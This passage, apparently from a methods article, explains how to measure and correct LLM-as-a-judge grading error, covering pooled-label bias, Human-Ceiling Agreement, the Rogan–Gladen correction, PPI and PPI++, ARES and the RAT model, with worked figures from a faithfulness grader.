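Researchers often combine several people's labels into one, by majority or median, and compare the grader only with that pooled label. This can make the grader look more accurate than the people even when it is not. Suppose the grader and each person judge 80% of answers correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Two people will then agree on 68% of answers. A majority of three people is right 90% of the time, so the grader agrees with the majority on 74%. A fourth person would also agree with that majority on 74%.

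He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, made this fairer comparison by measuring each person's ratings against the median of the others'. They reanalyzed three software benchmarks in which people and models had rated code summaries, programmers' notes about code changes, and the readability of code. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for some of the items on which people disagreed most.

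| Contested items | Model and pooled label | People and each other | Held-out person and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a note explains the reason for a change (GPT-4) | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Content of Java code summaries (GPT-4-turbo) | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Content of Python code summaries (GPT-4-turbo) | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

For the notes, most of GPT-4's lead disappears in the fairer comparison, and the remaining 0.06 could be chance. For the code summaries, the lead remains, but it may come from how the items were chosen. A summary counts as contested when the human raters disagree on it, so those raters are certain to show poor agreement on the contested summaries. An outsider's ratings played no part in the choice. To test this, He and colleagues put one rater in the model's role and picked the contested summaries using only the other two raters' disagreements. That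 rater also seemed to beat the others, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

Over all items, the best models from the original studies scored below the held-out people in all nine comparisons, though two of the gaps were small or uncertain. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. All of these data are five-point ratings from software tasks, and they cover partly subjective qualities such as readability. Whether a passage gives a refund time is less subjective, so the effect of pooling may be smaller for faithfulness, but pooling will still make a grader look better than it is wherever people make independent mistakes.

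For cases that need a single score, He and colleagues propose *Human-Ceiling Agreement*. For each item *i*, let *D* be the average distance between the grader's rating and the people's, *C* the average distance between the people's own ratings, and *R* the distance expected from random ratings. Then

$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (R_i - D_i)}{\sum_i w_i (R_i - C_i)} \qquad w_i = \max(0,\ R_i - C_i)$$

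A random grader scores 0, and one that agrees with the human raters as closely as they agree with each other scores 1. Items on which the raters agree are weighted most heavily. An item that three people rated 5, 5 and 5 gets a large weight, while one rated 1, 3 and 5 gets none. This avoids pooled labels, but a good score is little evidence of how the grader handles disputed answers.

### Correcting a measured rate

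Suppose the shop's two judges label 200 random answers, settle their disagreements, and find 30 unfaithful answers and 170 faithful ones. The grader had flagged 24 of the 30 (a true positive rate, or TPR, of 80%) and 17 of the 170 (a false positive rate, or FPR, of 10%). If those rates hold for the whole log, the 20% of answers that it flagged must consist of 80% of the unfaithful ones and 10% of the faithful ones. Solving for the true rate of unfaithful answers gives

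$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} = \frac{0.20 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} \approx 0.14$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form and notes that it assumes a grader better than random guessing. The formula can return an impossible value. If the grader had flagged only 8% of the log, the estimate would be −3%, a sign that the measured error rates don't fit the log.

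The 14% estimate is quite uncertain. By a formula in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 200 random labels give a 95% margin of about six points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 21%. Much of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, because most answers are faithful. With 17 false alarms in 170, the true false positive rate could easily be 6% or 14%, which would change the estimate to 19% or 9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes narrowing the interval by adjusting the mix of examples that people label.

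A simulation can also give the interval. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews into similar and not similar. On 164 labeled pairs, it had correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time redrawing the 82 reviewed papers at random and varying the two error rates, and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They redrew whole papers because pairs from the same paper tend to resemble each other. The shop should likewise redraw whole questions if its log contains many answers to the same question.

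### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) skips the two error rates and measures only how far the grader's average is off. In the sample of 200, the grader flagged 41 answers (20.5%), while people found 30 unfaithful (15%). PPI subtracts that difference from the grader's rate on the whole log:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{PPI}} = \text{flagged in log} - (\text{flagged in sample} - \text{unfaithful in sample}) = 0.20 - (0.205 - 0.15) = 0.145$$

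A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight, λ, to give the grader:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{PPI++}} = \text{unfaithful in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{flagged in log} - \text{flagged in sample})$$

A λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, a λ of 0 ignores the grader, and the best value here is about 0.5. The margins below come from applying the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues to the shop's figures.

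| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's flags alone | 20.0% | ±0.8 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 15.0% | ±4.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 14.3% | ±6.4 |
| PPI | 14.5% | ±4.7 |
| PPI++ | 14.7% | ±3.9 |

Using the grader's flags alone gives the worst estimate, and its margin is the narrowest only because it ignores the grader's mistakes. Ordinary PPI is barely more precise than using the human labels alone, and Rogan–Gladen is less precise, because it uses the labeled sample only to measure the grader's error rates and ignores what the sample shows directly about the share of unfaithful answers. PPI++ improves precision about as much as adding a little over 100 human labels would. Rogan–Gladen's one advantage is that the labeled answers don't have to be a random sample of the log, as long as the grader's error rates are the same on the labeled answers as on the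 log.

ARES uses prediction-powered inference (PPI) to put a 95% confidence interval around each RAG system's score, then ranks the systems by the midpoints. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried between 25 and 400 human labels and concluded that at least 150 were necessary. They tested the faithfulness score on two sets of answers that people had labeled, using 200 labels for each correction. ARES estimated that 47.8% of the first set was faithful (the true figure was 45.8%) and 83.5% of the second (the true figure was 85.9%). Its grader was right about only 62.5% of the answers in the first set, so a corrected average can be close even when more than a third of the grades are wrong.

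On real RAG systems, the intervals averaged 7.4 points wide for context relevance and 6.1 for answer relevance, so the midpoints alone can't reliably rank two systems a point or two apart. ARES also uses the same human labels to decide when to stop training its graders. The graders may therefore do slightly better on those examples than on new ones, which would make the correction too small.

### EvidentialRAG's audit

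In *EVIDENTIALRAG*, Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026) used a human audit to adjust published results. Their system estimates how much its sources conflict, then answers, explains the disagreement or declines to answer. Two people independently labeled 200 responses for support, contradiction, acknowledgment of conflict and whether a refusal was appropriate. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.79 to 0.85, and a third person settled disagreements.

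The audit raised the system's measured hallucination rate on a set of ambiguous questions from 33.1% to 34.8% and lowered the share of conflicts that the system handled well from 52.5% to 51.2%. Both changes made the system look worse, which is to Hossain and colleagues' credit. However, the 1.7-point adjustment is a net change of three or four responses in 200. The published agreement figures suggest that the grader and the audit disagreed on roughly 10% of responses. If so, the adjustment has a margin of error of more than four points either way, and the audit can't show whether the grader's rate was too low or too high.

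The published margin of 1.2 points covers only variation between three runs of the system, not this sampling error. The sample was also deliberately balanced between correct and incorrect outputs, so its average error may differ from the error on ordinary output. The main rival, Corrective RAG, was still listed at its uncorrected rate of 45.3%. A fair correction probably wouldn't eliminate a gap of more than ten points, but the size of the gap is less certain than it appears in the table of results.

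### The RAT, a model of the whole system

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, build the correction into a larger statistical model. It has three yes-or-no variables: whether retrieval found everything needed (*R*), whether the generator abstained (*A*), and whether the final answer was correct (*T*). The model takes these in the order in which they happen. It estimates how often retrieval succeeds, then how often the generator abstains after a success and after a failure, and finally how often the answer is correct in each of those cases.

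The generator succeeds if it abstains after a failed retrieval or answers correctly after a successful one. A correct answer from memory after a failed retrieval counts as a failure. On real Google queries, three generators using the same retriever answered 23.9%, 24.2% and 24.3% of questions correctly. By this definition, however, the success rate was 16.4% for the first generator, which almost never abstained, and 41.4% and 49.6% for the other two.

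The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a broad range of values for each probability and narrows that range as labels are added. It can use incomplete records, which helps a developer decide what to pay people to label. If retrieval failed, the developer only needs to know whether the generator abstained, so only answers given after a successful retrieval have to be checked for correctness. Labels for retrieval are therefore more informative about generator success than labels for correctness.

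Automatic grades enter the model as noisy evidence, with error rates that depend on *R*, *A* and *T*. They added little when von Däniken and colleagues supplemented 200 fully labeled examples with 5,000 that only GPT-4o-mini had graded. The 95% interval narrowed from 9.4 points to 8.0 for generator success and from 12.5 to 11.5 for correctness, and the average error hardly changed.

They blame false positives, since the grader accepted 32% to 43% of the answers that the benchmark counted as wrong. Some of those answers may have been correct, because the benchmark required an exact match with the reference answer, including capitals and articles. It would reject "the Beatles" if the reference was "The Beatles". A better grader, or fairer reference labels, might have made the 5,000 extra grades more useful.

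### When one correction doesn't fit every system

A grader's error rates can differ between systems, so a developer comparing several systems can be misled by measuring them once and reusing them. Suppose a second chatbot also gives unfaithful answers 14% of the time, but its wordier style makes the grader wrongly flag 20% of its faithful answers instead of 10%. The grader will flag 29% of its answers. Correcting that figure with the first chatbot's error rates gives 27%, so the second chatbot appears to be unfaithful almost twice as often as the first, although their true rates are equal. The correction widens the apparent gap between them from 9 points to 12.

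*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead. The grader was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

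Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's error rates for each system, with intervals, and weakening the conclusion if the rates differ. The comparison can still be wrong when the rates are similar. On mathematics questions, the grader's performance didn't clearly differ between the two models, but the shared correction still produced a confident estimate of an 8.9-point gap between models that were practically tied.

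### How much agreement is enough?

How much agreement a grader needs depends on what the developer will do with the grades. A ranking of systems can still be correct with a kappa as low as TREC's 0.33 if the grader makes each kind of mistake about equally often on every system. The shop's grader would shrink a true gap of five points to 3.5, which is still detectable in a large sample. If two systems are nearly equal, even a small difference between the grader's error rates on them could reverse their order, despite a high overall kappa.

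No level of agreement with human labels makes a grader's raw figure a safe estimate of a rate. The shop's grader has a kappa of 0.61, which researchers often call "substantial", but its raw figure is 20% when the best estimates are 14% or 15%. Arawjo simulated researchers testing for differences directly on graders' scores. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a very consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias toward one system looks statistically significant.

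The more closely a grader agrees with people, the more it adds to a set of human labels. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the squared correlation between the grader and people should be at least 0.4 for the grader to be worth using, and that below 0.2 the grader is too poor to use. The shop's grader has a squared correlation of 0.38, which fits the modest gain from PPI++.

Acting on a single answer requires the most accurate grader, because mistakes can't cancel out. In the shop's sample, 24 of the 41 flags were right, so blocking every flagged answer would stop 24 bad answers and 17 good ones. For 95% of flags to be right at the same catch rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to below 1%. It would have to be lower still if unfaithful answers were rarer. If only 1% of answers were unfaithful, about 7% of this grader's flags would be right.

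Of the 159 answers the grader passed, 6 were unfaithful. A shop might accept that error rate for questions about postage, but a hospital probably couldn't for questions about doses. The same grader could still flag answers for a person to read first, since a wrong flag would then waste only a few minutes.
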